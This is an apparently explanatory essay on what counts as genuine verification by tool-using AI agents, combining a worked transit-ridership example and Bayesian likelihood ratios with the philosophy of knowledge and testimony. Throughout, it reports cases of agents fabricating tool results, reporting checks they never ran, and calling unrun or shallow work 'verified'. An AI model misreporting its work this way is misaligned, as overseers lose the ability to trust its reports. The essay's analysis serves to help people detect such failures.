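# What would count as genuine verification by a tool-using AI agent

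## What happens when an AI agent checks a claim

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can use tools. It can search the web, open documents, query a database or run code, then read the results and decide what to do next. People use agents for research, bookkeeping and programming, and the agents' reports often contain a sentence like "I verified this figure against the source." The overseer, the person or institution that relies on the report, usually sees that sentence and little of the work behind it.

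An AI agent that calls a claim "verified" may have run a check that could have exposed an error, or it may only have judged how plausible the claim sounds, without consulting any new evidence. Plausibility judgements are useful because a model trained on a large part of the written record will often get them right. But they miss false claims that sound true, which are the main reason to verify anything.

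### The tool loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, connects it to tools such as a browser or a database. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, sets out the steps and explains that the model "never runs anything on its own." If a user asks about the weather in Oslo, the harness sends the model the question along with a description of a weather tool and the inputs it accepts. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in "Oslo". The harness fetches the weather and sends the result back as text, together with the whole conversation so far. The model then writes either another tool call or its answer.

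Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search, and the model may search several times before the programmer's application receives anything. This loop has a maximum number of rounds. If the model reaches it, the reply comes back marked as incomplete, and the application has to send it back for the model to continue.

The model can rely only on a tool's description and the text the tool returns, even if a search returns last year's page or a query returns nothing because a name was misspelt. The harness handles every call and can keep a record, called a trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, uses the term for everything an agent takes in or produces during a run, from the instructions and search queries to the tool outputs and the final response. A trace can often show whether a call took place, but how much it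 proves depends on who keeps it and what it leaves out.

The model writes its final report the way it writes everything else, piece by piece, as a continuation of the text so far. If that text includes a tool result, the result will normally shape what follows. But unless somebody builds a rule into the harness to prevent it, the model can write "I verified this" without a tool result.

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) found that agents sometimes reported a tool's result when no tool had run. The study tested 13 agents, most of them on older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Depending on the model, agents reported results this way in zero to 42.5 percent of runs. The harness caused much of the problem. A model would write its tool call and final answer together, before any result could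 arrive, and the harness would accept the answer and end the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool. The answer then gave whatever result the model expected. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61 percent of runs under this harness and 93.5 percent under a different interface, so the figures depend on the harness as well as the model.

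A model can also report a lookup when it has no tool to look anything up with. The forum post *Qwen3 Fabricates Tool Results and Ignores Safety Contracts* describes a test that asked several models for Apple's current share price without giving them any tools. Qwen3 32B wrote in its reasoning that a stock-price tool was available, then answered $193.67. Llama 4 replied that it could not look up live prices. The test ran only 6 to 14 trials per condition, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so it doesn't show how often this happens now. But a price from a real lookup would have read the same as Qwen3's, so a reader could not tell from the answer alone whether the model had looked it up.

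Inspecting the form of a tool call does not help much either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, describes "tool-bypass", in which a model simulates a tool's output instead of calling the tool. Software that validates tool calls can confirm that the inputs have the right format, but not that the call ran or that the inputs express the question the agent meant to ask.

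### One claim, four ways to verify it

The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. A city's transit agency says in a press release that bus ridership rose 12 percent in 2025. An editor at a local magazine wants to print the figure and asks an AI agent to verify it first. The agent might do at least four things.

The agent might answer from memory, without making a tool call. Its training text may contain nothing about this city's buses in 2025, but it contains plenty about passengers returning to public transport after the pandemic, and 12 percent is consistent with that. The agent writes that it has verified the figure. It would very likely have written the same if the press release had given 10 or 14 percent.

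The agent might run a search and read only the results page, which shows an excerpt of a sentence or two for each link. One excerpt repeats the claim that bus ridership rose 12 percent in 2025, and the agent reports the claim as verified without opening any of the links. This time the agent did call a tool and read something new. But a search for a statement tends to turn up pages that contain it, so the agent has learned that the claim is in circulation, which the editor already knew.

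The agent might read a news article to the end. The article gives the 12 percent figure and quotes the head of the transit agency, but the reporter worked from the press release. If the press office made a mistake, the article repeats it, and an agent that cites the article as a second source has counted the press office twice.

The agent might instead open the transit agency's table of monthly passenger counts and calculate the increase. Say the months of 2024 add up to 40.0 million boardings and those of 2025 to 44.8 million. The increase is 4.8 million, or 12 percent, so the claim holds. Had the 2025 total been 42.8 million, the increase would have been 7 percent, and the agent could have told the editor that the claim was wrong. The monthly counts can expose the error if a press officer compared one December with another, included a tram line, or mistyped a digit.

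An agent's checks cannot expose every error. If new door sensors began counting some passengers twice in January 2025, both the monthly table and the press release would be wrong. Recomputing the figure from the table tests the press office's arithmetic and choice of dates, but not the accuracy of the sensors.

All four reports can end with the word "verified", and an editor who sees only the reports has no way to tell them apart.

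### Five questions to ask of any check

Five questions bring out the differences. They are this reference's own working test, not an established standard.

1. Did the check happen? (Occurrence.) An agent can report a check that it never ran, as when it answers the ridership question from memory.
2. Was the evidence independent of the claim? (Independence.) The supposed second source may have copied the first, as the newspaper copied the press release.
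3. Could the check have failed? (Discrimination.) A search for the claim's own wording will pass a false claim about as easily as a true one.
4. Did the conclusion follow the result? (Uptake.) An agent can get 7 percent from the monthly counts and confirm the 12 percent anyway.
5. Does the report say no more than the agent checked? (Accurate report.) An agent can add up the monthly counts and then vouch for the sensors that produced them.

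Discrimination is the easiest of these to overlook, because a check without it can still leave a normal-looking trace. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, includes a case in which the agent was given faulty evidence and the right course was to decline to report verified findings. The agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, called a verification tool that compared only timestamps and could not detect implausible locations. The tool returned a pass, and the agent concluded that "timestamps have been verified and are in full alignment." That may well have been true, but it had no bearing on the fault in the evidence.

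Anthropic describes a more serious case in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document it published on the model's abilities and risks. An employee had the model monitor a software release. The model searched the logs for one error name and reported that all was well, with "no error signal at all", while some 77,000 errors were accumulating under other names. The model did search real logs, but a search for one name could not find the other errors. Statisticians would say the report had a likelihood ratio close to one, meaning that the model was nearly as likely to report a healthy release when the release was broken as when it was sound.

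Besides ignoring a bad number, an agent can acknowledge a problem without changing what it does next. In another case in *AgentAbstain*, a task required a word-counting tool that did not exist. The agent told the user the tool was missing, then carried out the later steps that depended on the count. Wang and colleagues distinguish between what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome and what supports it. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it. Even when a trace shows a search just before a conclusion, the search results may not support that conclusion.

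An accurate report can make even a weak check useful. If the agent writes "a local newspaper gives the same figure, apparently from the press release; I did not open the monthly counts", the editor knows what remains to be checked. An agent that made no tool call can say that the figure sounds plausible but that it has not checked it. Neither report misleads the editor, but using the same word, such as "verified", for both of these cases and for recomputing the figure would.

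### A true claim and a checked claim

If ridership did rise 12 percent, a grader who compared the answer with the truth would mark the agent that answered from memory as correct, even though its claim to have verified the figure was false.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave the model Qwen3-32B a small table of candidates and asked whether exactly one of them met the stated conditions. One entry was missing. The model was told that missing meant unknown, not false, and it could have found the value with a single call to a lookup tool. To decide whether the model needed the lookup, a separate program tried every value that the entry could take. If the right answer changed with the value, the visible table did not determine the answer. A model that still named a definite winner was making an unsupported claim, meaning one that the agent presents as established although the evidence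 it has seen does not settle it.

In 21 of 64 such cases, the model named a winner without looking up the missing entry. Ten of those answers were wrong and eleven were right by chance. A grader checking only correctness would have passed 54 of the 64 answers, but only 43 were supported by evidence. When the program then supplied the missing entry in the 21 cases, the model corrected all ten wrong answers and kept the eleven right ones, which the evidence now supported. These were artificial puzzles in one particular set-up, and a second model, Gemma 4, made the lookup every time in a larger test of the same kind. The experiment matters here because it separates correct answers from supported ones, not because of how often the model skipped the lookup.

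An editor who asks an agent to verify a claim in a press release has already read the release and found nothing odd in it. If the agent also judges only whether the claim is plausible, it adds little and is likely to miss the same errors she missed. She therefore has reason to care how the agent reached its answer, although for a single low-stakes question an overseer can reasonably care only whether the answer is true.

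An agent can also check a claim honestly and get it wrong. If the sensors on the buses were faulty, an agent could open the monthly counts, add them correctly, report exactly what it did, and still confirm a false claim. That agent would have verified the claim, because verification lowers the chance of error but doesn't eliminate it.

### Claims about the agent's own work

The claims so far have been about the world, such as a ridership figure or a share price. Agents also act and then make claims about their own work, such as "I fixed the bug and the tests pass" or "I have updated all the records", and they say they have verified these too. This reference covers both kinds.

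The two differ in where the evidence lies. Bus passengers had boarded or not before the agent started work, but when the editor asks the agent to correct the ridership figure in five old articles, the agent's own edits determine whether the claim "all five now have the right figure" is true. The agent's account of those edits is poor evidence, because whatever led it to skip an article may also lead it to report the article as done. Reopening the five pages gives better evidence. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which the model is prompted to list up to five parts of the task that it suspects are not done. The faults it is told to look for include acting on only some of the objects the task names and acting on the wrong objects. Each suspicion must be one that checking the environment could settle, which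 in effect asks for discrimination in advance.

Much of this work already comes with checks, but an agent can run several of them and skip the most important one. In a review of 886 everyday uses of Claude Mythos 5 inside the company, Anthropic describes a case in which the model edited a workflow that produced revenue reports. The model did check the workflow's structure, permissions and data types, but it did not run the workflow, as it was supposed to. It told the user that the change was "verified end-to-end", and the workflow failed when the user immediately ran it. Anthropic counted 16 cases among the 886 in which the model reported work as done or verified when it was not. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

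An agent often makes both kinds of claim in one sentence. "I recomputed the increase from the monthly counts and it is 12 percent" contains a claim about buses and a claim about what the agent did. The agent's word gives the editor reason to believe the first only if the second is true. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research in which a model's claim about what it had done was false. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified" when it had not been. When someone challenged this, the model reread the script and found that the code assigned the expected value as the result instead of calculating it. OpenAI describes the overall rate of misaligned behaviour in such work as low.

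## What makes a check count as evidence

When an agent tells an editor that a figure is "verified", how much more confident she should become depends on how confident she was before she asked and on what the agent would have told her if the figure had been wrong. Bayes' rule, the theorem that describes how evidence should change a belief, combines the two.

### The likelihood ratio of a "verified" report

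Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the editor knows from experience that about seven in ten of the transit agency's press figures hold up. Her probability that bus ridership rose 12 percent is then 0.70, and her odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. When the agent reports, she multiplies:

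odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P("verified" if the claim is true) / P("verified" if the claim is false)

To turn odds back into a probability, she divides them by themselves plus one.

Suppose the agent that searches for the claim's own wording passes 98 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, because websites copy false press releases almost as readily as true ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09. The search raises the editor's odds to 2.54 and her probability by about two percentage points, to about 0.72.

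Now suppose the agent adds up the monthly passenger counts, and this check passes 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones. The ratio is 19, which raises the odds to about 44 and the probability to about 0.98. The recalculation passes fewer true claims than the search does, perhaps because the agent sometimes reads the wrong column, but it is the better check because it rejects nearly all the false ones.

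Both calculations assume that the agent ran the check. Suppose that in 10 percent of cases it writes "verified" without recalculating, whether or not the claim is true. It then reports a true claim as verified with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955, and a false one with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145. The ratio falls from 19 to about 6.6, and the editor's probability that the claim is true falls to about 0.94. Her risk of printing a false figure rises from about 2 percent to about 6 percent.

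| What the agent does | Likelihood ratio of "verified" | Belief after "verified" | Belief after "could not confirm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the claim's wording | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Recalculates from monthly counts | 19 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Recalculates, but skips the check 10 percent of the time | 6.6 | 0.94 | 0.11 |

Skipped checks don't weaken a reported failure as evidence (last column), because this agent reports a failure only after running the check. They do limit how strong a reported pass can be as evidence. With 10 percent of checks skipped, even a flawless check could not push the ratio above 10. Improving the recalculation until it passed only 1 percent of false claims would raise the ratio from 6.6 to about 8.8, while cutting the skipping to 1 percent without changing the recalculation would raise it to about 16.

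The editor's confidence after a check also depends on her confidence before it. If the press release had made a startling claim that she thought only 10 percent likely to be true, a "verified" with a likelihood ratio of 19 would raise that to about 68 percent. Even after this large increase, there would be nearly one chance in three that the claim was false.

These rates are invented, and an editor seldom knows the real ones. A single rate for "false claims" also combines every way a claim can be false. Suppose one in twenty false ridership figures comes from faulty door sensors and the rest come from press office errors. A recalculation that catches all the press office errors but none of the sensor faults passes 5 percent of false claims overall. For an editor worried only about the sensors, the same check has a ratio of about one.

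### Which errors a check has to catch

Philosophers have approached this problem by asking how knowledge differs from a belief that happens to be true. Robert Nozick argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, a condition now called sensitivity. Applying it means imagining the world changed just enough to make the claim false. The agent's belief about ridership is sensitive if it rests on the monthly counts, but not if it rests on a search for the press release's wording.

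The standard objection is that sensitivity conflicts with closure, the principle that people know whatever they correctly deduce from things they know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with a sceptical puzzle. A man knows that he has hands, and having hands entails that he is not a handless brain in a vat, fed false experiences. If he were such a brain, he would still believe that he wasn't, so his belief about the vat is not sensitive. On Nozick's account, he knows that he has hands but not that he isn't a handless brain. Nozick accepted this result and gave up closure as a general principle.

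Many philosophers found this consequence unacceptable. Wolff (1998), in *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)*, points to a related oddity that Nozick himself noticed. On his account, a person can know "p and q" without knowing q. In the ridership example, suppose the agent believes that the press figure matches the monthly counts and that the door sensors are accurate. The easiest way for this pair of claims to be false is a mistake in the press office, which the agent would have caught. Its belief in the pair is therefore sensitive, even though it did nothing to test the sensors.

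One reply applies the condition to the reasons for a belief instead of the belief itself. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* proposes that a true belief is knowledge if it rests on reasons that would not have obtained had the belief been false, and argues that this version keeps closure. The dispute continues, and Barrington's *Where Tracking Loses Traction* presents thirteen new counterexamples to Nozick's theory. The failure of closure is less of a problem for verification than for knowledge, because nobody supposes that an agent that has checked a sum has also checked everything that follows from it. The oddity about pairs is more useful as a warning. An agent can bundle a tested claim with an untested one and call the bundle verified, so an overseer has to ask about each claim separately.

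Fred Dretske asked which possibilities a person must rule out to know something. In his best-known example, visitors to a zoo see a striped animal in the zebra pen. They can tell a zebra from a tiger, but not from a cleverly painted mule. Dretske held that they can still know it is a zebra, because the painted mule is not a relevant alternative. Stine (1976) agrees about ordinary circumstances, "in zoos of integrity", where nobody needs to look for a paint can.

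Critics object that everything depends on what counts as "relevant", so anyone could dismiss an inconvenient possibility as irrelevant. *Epistemic Operators* (Dretske 2016, reprinted from 1970) gives a criterion that at least limits the choice. An alternative is relevant only if it might have come about in the existing circumstances had the actual state of affairs not. Relevance then depends on the facts of the situation rather than on what is convenient for the person checking. If a city has used the same door sensors for ten years, an agent can reasonably take the counts as given. If the city replaced its sensors in January 2025, double counting becomes a relevant explanation for a 12 percent rise, and the agent needs to rule it out. The criterion doesn't settle every case, since people can disagree about what might easily have happened, but the agent can use it to work out what to check,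 in this case when the sensors were installed.

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a severe test. This means that the data fit the hypothesis and that the test was very likely to produce a worse fit if the hypothesis were false.

The severity of a check depends on the whole procedure, including unreported attempts. Suppose the agent first compares calendar years and doesn't get 12 percent. It then tries financial years, adds the trams, leaves out the school buses, and stops when some version gives 12. If each calculation has an independent 5 percent chance of matching a false figure, five attempts have a 23 percent chance of at least one match. The final calculation looks the same as if the agent had done it first, but the likelihood ratio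 of "verified" has dropped from 19 to at most about 4.4.

Bayesian critics such as Colin Howson object that a hypothesis can pass a severe test and still be almost certainly false. If only one claim in a thousand of some kind is true, a check with a likelihood ratio of 19 raises the probability of a claim that passes to just 2 percent. Mayo replies that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. She also denies that the share of true claims in some pool is evidence about the particular claim drawn from it. An editor deciding whether to print a claim does need its probability, and so has to consider how often such claims turn out true, while someone judging whether the agent did its job needs to know how severe its check was.

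### Right by luck

In 1963, Edmund Gettier argued that a person can have a true belief, and good reasons for it, and still not know. Goldman (1976) gives a well-known case of this kind in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*. Henry drives through the countryside, sees a barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. But the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to have looked at a real barn. He would have formed the same belief in front of a fake. Many philosophers would deny that Henry knows he is seeing a barn, though some would disagree.

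An agent can be in Henry's position. Suppose it searches for statistics on the city's buses and gets ten pages, nine of which a content farm has filled with made-up numbers. The agent happens to open the accurate page and reads the right figure, but it cannot tell that page from the other nine.

An agent can also reach the right answer by luck after making a mistake. Suppose it opens the table for the wrong pair of years, and ridership happened to rise 12 percent then too. It has made a real tool call and read a genuine document, and it adds correctly and confirms the claim about 2025, which is true. But that table would have given 12 percent whatever happened in 2025, so finding 12 percent there has a likelihood ratio of one. The eleven unsupported answers that turned out correct in Bronder's experiment were lucky in a simpler way, because the model had looked nothing up.

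An answer that is right by luck does the editor no harm today, but it gives her no reason to expect the same method to be right next time.

### When a second source adds something

An agent can strengthen a weak check by finding another source, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) considers sources that answer a yes-or-no question correctly five times in six. Such a source says yes with probability 5/6 when the answer is yes and 1/6 when it is no, a likelihood ratio of 5. If two of these sources are independent, both say yes with probability 25/36 when the answer is yes and 1/36 when it is no, so the ratio rises to 25. If the second source copies the first, the two always agree, and the ratio stays at 5.

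The editor began at a probability of 0.70. One source of this quality raises it to 0.92, and a second independent source raises it to 0.98. If the agent finds only copies of the first source, the probability stays at 0.92, however many there are. Journalists call the danger of mistaking copies for independent sources circular reporting.

Independent sources often agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that one source copied the other. Two sources that are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Barnett therefore defines two sources as fully independent if learning the first source's answer doesn't change the probability of the second's, both when the claim is known to be true and when it is known to be false.

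Between copying and full independence lies a large middle ground. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out what a second opinion adds there. Write X for the event that the first expert believes the claim and Y for the event that the second does. The ratio for both together is

[P(X if true) / P(X if false)] × [P(Y given X, if true) / P(Y given X, if false)]

The left-hand bracket is the value of the first opinion by itself, and the right-hand bracket is what the second opinion adds. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the guru has accepted a claim, a follower will accept it with probability 1 whether it is true or false, so the right-hand bracket is 1 / 1. Adding a thousand followers therefore leaves the ratio unchanged, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru.

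The followers needn't be perfectly obedient. If one agrees with the guru 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, the bracket still equals one as long as the percentage is the same for the guru's true and false beliefs. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The second expert adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first is right than when he is wrong. That can happen if she reaches her view by a separate route, such as her own experiment, or if she listens to the first expert's reasons and looks for objections he missed.

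### The dispute over followers

David Coady replied in 2006 that even uncritical followers' agreement can be evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the dispute, relay his example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know nothing about meteorology but still be good judges of meteorologists. A newcomer who learns that many sensible people rely on this forecaster, who has a good record, has more reason to believe the forecast that tomorrow will be cold. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Most climate scientists may depend on a few colleagues for a particular result, but they are well placed to judge which colleagues to trust.

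Goldman's formula can accommodate this, though Coady presents it as a refutation of Goldman. The newcomer doesn't know how good the forecaster is. Good forecasters are right more often and attract more followers, so for her, a following is more likely if the forecast is true than if it is false. The right-hand bracket is then slightly above one. Once she has seen the forecaster's record, the followers give her no more evidence.

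In 2013, Jennifer Lackey distinguished blind reliance from what she calls autonomous reliance, in which a person assesses the source and stays alert to signs that it is wrong. Barnett discusses her argument using a logic exam in which Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. If Chad first checks Beth's working, or at least considers whether she is good at logic, his agreement seems to provide some evidence, even though his answer depends entirely on hers. Lackey accepts that blind copying would add no evidence, but she thinks this is because Chad would be behaving irrationally and so would not be Beth's equal as a judge. In her view, no general rule about dependence is needed to explain it.

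Barnett answers with a hypothetical case in which nobody is irrational. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If all of them judge a chicken to be male, the probability that it is male is 0.9, the same as if only one of them had looked. This is true even if they have never met or copied one another. Their opinions count as one because anyone who knew the method could have predicted all the other verdicts from the first.

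The predictability test also applies to Chad's agreement with Beth. Barnett supposes that when Beth makes a mistake, Chad has a 50 percent chance of finding and correcting it. If Beth is right five times in six and Chad never spoils a correct answer, the two agree on a true answer with probability 5/6 and on a false one with probability 1/12. The ratio is 10, twice the ratio for Beth's answer alone but well short of 25. If Chad is known never to change an answer after checking it, the ratio is still 5, however carefully he reads. So Lackey is right that a dependent opinion can add support. It does so to the extent that it might have been different had the first opinion been wrong.

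The reporter who worked from the transit agency's press release is in much the same position. By running the story, she showed that she generally trusts the press office, which is slight evidence, but her article adds no evidence about the number itself.

Coady goes further and defends rumours, arguing that they usually gain credibility as they spread because each person who hears one decides whether it is plausible enough to pass on. Alexandra objects that a false story will survive this filter if it fits what the group already believes, as the blood libel against Jews did in medieval Europe. Research on workplace rumours supports Coady within limits. These rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so over time, but the listeners have a stake in the truth, some of them have inside information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. Without such conditions, people who consider only whether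 a story sounds right will pass on plausible falsehoods.

Coady's own book, *What to Believe Now*, contains a slip of this sort, which a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* traces to its origin. Coady writes that Tom Ridge, a former US homeland security secretary, admitted that the Bush administration had manipulated terror alerts for political advantage. His source was a blog post about Ridge's memoir, but the post said only that Ridge felt pushed to raise the alert level before an election. In the memoir itself, Ridge writes only that two colleagues urged a higher level, that he wondered about their motives, and that the level stayed where it was. Reading more blog posts would not have helped Coady, because only the memoir could have shown him the mistake.

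### Two runs of one model, and two similar models

Developers often have a second agent check the work of the first. If both run on the same model and answer from memory, they apply the same method twice, like Barnett's chicken-sexers.

Their answers may still differ, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. Barnett's example shows why this doesn't make the answers independent. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes down the opposite. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty from hers, and he is right more often than not. But anyone who already has Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six.

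Each run of a language model gives a noisy reading of what the model is disposed to say, so repeating a question helps up to a point. Suppose the model's disposition is right five times in six, and each run reports it faithfully nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. One "yes" is then about 3.3 times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. Two in agreement raise this ratio to 4.7 and three to just under 5, but further runs can't take it past 5, because repetition removes random slips and doesn't correct what the model learned wrongly.

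Two agents running on the same model are more independent when they consult different evidence. If one adds up passenger counts and the other works from audited fare revenue, a mistyped digit in the counts will mislead only the first. But both may still misread their evidence in the same way, for instance by confusing a fiscal year with a calendar year. If the second agent sees only the first one's report, the value of its approval depends on how often it rejects wrong reports.

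Two models trained on many of the same web pages may both repeat a wrong figure because they learned it from the same widely copied article. Goldman discussed a similar problem about human experts with another philosopher, John Pollock. Pollock suggested that, without evidence to the contrary, people may treat experts' opinions as independent and simply count how many experts hold a view. Goldman disagreed, writing that even when neither expert has influenced the other, it is "extremely common" for both to have absorbed the views of some third party.

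An overseer can measure how much two models' errors overlap by taking false claims that the first model passed and counting how many the second also passes. Suppose the second model passes 95 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.75. If it passes 80 percent of the false claims that the first model passed, and still passes 95 percent of the true ones, its agreement multiplies those odds by about 1.2.

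## When an agent's word is enough: the philosophy of testimony

Few overseers have measured how often an agent approves false claims. The editor has only the agent's statement, "I checked the agency's data", and has to decide whether to believe it. Philosophers use "testimony" for whatever people learn from being told, in or out of court. Gelfert (2018) explains in *Testimony* that most of them agree it is an important source of knowledge but disagree about how and when people learn from it.

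### Positive reasons to trust a speaker

The philosopher David Hume argued in the 1740s that people trust testimony because experience has taught them that reports usually match the facts. Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* quotes him attributing this trust to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Philosophers who follow Hume are called reductionists because they reduce testimony to perception, memory and inference. A listener hears a statement, remembers that such statements have usually been true, and infers that this one is too.

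According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require a listener to have positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The listener must also have no remaining good reason to think the statement false. Reductionists argue that if positive reasons were not required, people could justifiably believe an unknown blogger simply because they knew nothing against him.

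Some reductionists look for evidence that people in general tell the truth. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody could gather it. A listener who asks Bill to confirm what Alice says then needs Carly to vouch for Bill, and so on, until the checks either return to someone already asked or never end. Elizabeth Fricker requires only reasons to trust a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, it is enough that he has usually been right about such things, which the listener could check by visiting his house.

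Even this requirement may be too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing the answer, and small children learn from their parents long before they can assess their parents' track record. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement. Tim Kenyon replies to the traveller's case that the setting can give a hearer reasons to believe an unknown speaker. A passer-by, for example, has little to gain from misdirecting a tourist.

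The editor can meet Fricker's requirement, but not by asking the agent whether it checked. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus recalls a lawyer who asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. The reply was only more testimony from the same speaker. A second agent's endorsement helps only if the editor has reasons to trust that agent.

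She could instead compare some of the agent's past reports with the trace, but she would need a fair number of them. An agent that skips one check in ten has about a 12 percent chance of passing twenty comparisons, but only about a 0.5 percent chance of passing fifty.

### Trust by default

Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, took the opposite view, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge have since defended versions of it. These anti-reductionists hold that a listener may believe what she is told unless she has a reason not to (a "defeater"). Reid thought people could trust speakers as they trust their eyes, without first proving them reliable, because God or nature has made humans inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and able to sense when a speaker is untrustworthy.

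Opponents say this makes people gullible. Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which says that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but no reason to believe it either, and believing it seems irrational. Some anti-reductionists reply that a listener must also stay alert for defeaters, though this may not help someone who knows nothing about aliens.

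Like the notebook, an agent's report is in good English, and the editor may know nothing for or against the system that wrote it. Reid's argument doesn't help her, because it depends on what humans are like. A language model learned to write from human text, in which people who wrote "I checked" had usually checked, and it can reproduce the sentence without the habit of checking. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) makes the related point that a model "inherits artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said something, where it came from and what counts against it.

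The editor may also know of cases in which agents reported checks they had not run, such as those in the developers' own system cards. That knowledge is a defeater for a bare "I checked". How strong a defeater it is depends on how common the cases are, but she needs further evidence, such as a trace, to set it aside. Reductionists and anti-reductionists therefore ask nearly the same of an overseer who knows of such cases. They disagree about an editor who has never heard of them. Anti-reductionists can say that she may believe the agent until she learns of them, while reductionists think she needs reasons to believe it from the start.

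### What the speaker has to contribute

Sanford Goldberg argues from two versions of a story that the listener's reasons cannot be all that matters. Wilma has known Fred for years and knows he is reliable. He tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day, and she believes him. In one version Fred knows this, and in the other he made it up, for the first time in his life, and happens to be right. Wilma listens equally carefully in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only if Fred knew.

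Lackey draws a similar lesson in *Learning from Words* (2008). The speaker has to be a reliable reporter, and the listener needs some positive reasons, though only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. This lets the traveller believe the stranger without letting the finder believe the notebook. But it makes justification depend on facts that the listener may be unable to see. Suppose two strangers, Rebecca and Umar, report on the traffic on different roads, and only Rebecca is reliable. It seems odd that a driver could justifiably believe Rebecca but not Umar when he has no reason to prefer either.

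This oddity is a useful warning for an overseer. Two agents can send the editor the same sentence, and she can be equally reasonable in believing both even though only one reports its checks reliably. Lackey's view requires the editor to have some reason for her trust and the agent to report reliably. Only testing can establish that reliability, so someone else has to do the testing if the editor cannot.

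Lackey also argues that people can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says. A creationist teacher who follows the textbook can teach her pupils that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they can come to know it. If Lackey is right, an overseer can learn from an agent's report without settling whether language models have beliefs. The pupils learn because the lesson comes from a reliable textbook, and the editor can likewise learn about ridership if the agent's report comes from a sound calculation.

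Burge and others go further and hold that the listener inherits the speaker's evidence. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend, the friend's belief rests on the proof. On this view, the editor's belief is only as well supported as the calculation behind the agent's report, and if the agent did no calculation, she inherits no evidence.

A case about two detectives counts against the inheritance view. One has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole some curry, and the other has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each says only that there was exactly one thief. A listener seems justified in believing this, although their combined evidence doesn't support it. Similarly, two agents might confirm the 12 percent figure from the same table, one assuming that the table includes trams and the other that it excludes them. An editor who sees only two "verified" reports will count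 this as agreement, so she should ask for the evidence along with the verdict.

### Taking responsibility for a claim

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think these accounts leave out what a speaker does when she tells somebody something. She invites the listener to trust her and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. On their view, this assurance is a different kind of reason for belief from evidence, because it supports a claim only because the speaker meant it to. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop, by contrast, is evidence that someone was there whether or not she meant to leave it.

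Lackey objects that an eavesdropper who hears the same words and knows as much about the speaker seems to have just as good a reason to believe them, though nobody has assured her of anything. Perhaps the speaker's responsibility helps because people take more care over statements they will have to answer for, but that would be ordinary evidence, which the eavesdropper could use too.

In either case, somebody has to be answerable. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that a speaker must be open to sanctions from the people it deals with even to assert something. They accept that further training for correctness may give a language model's output the function of describing the world, but they think such a model still fails the sanctions requirement. Schlangen (2025) states the principle in a keynote lecture: "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment."

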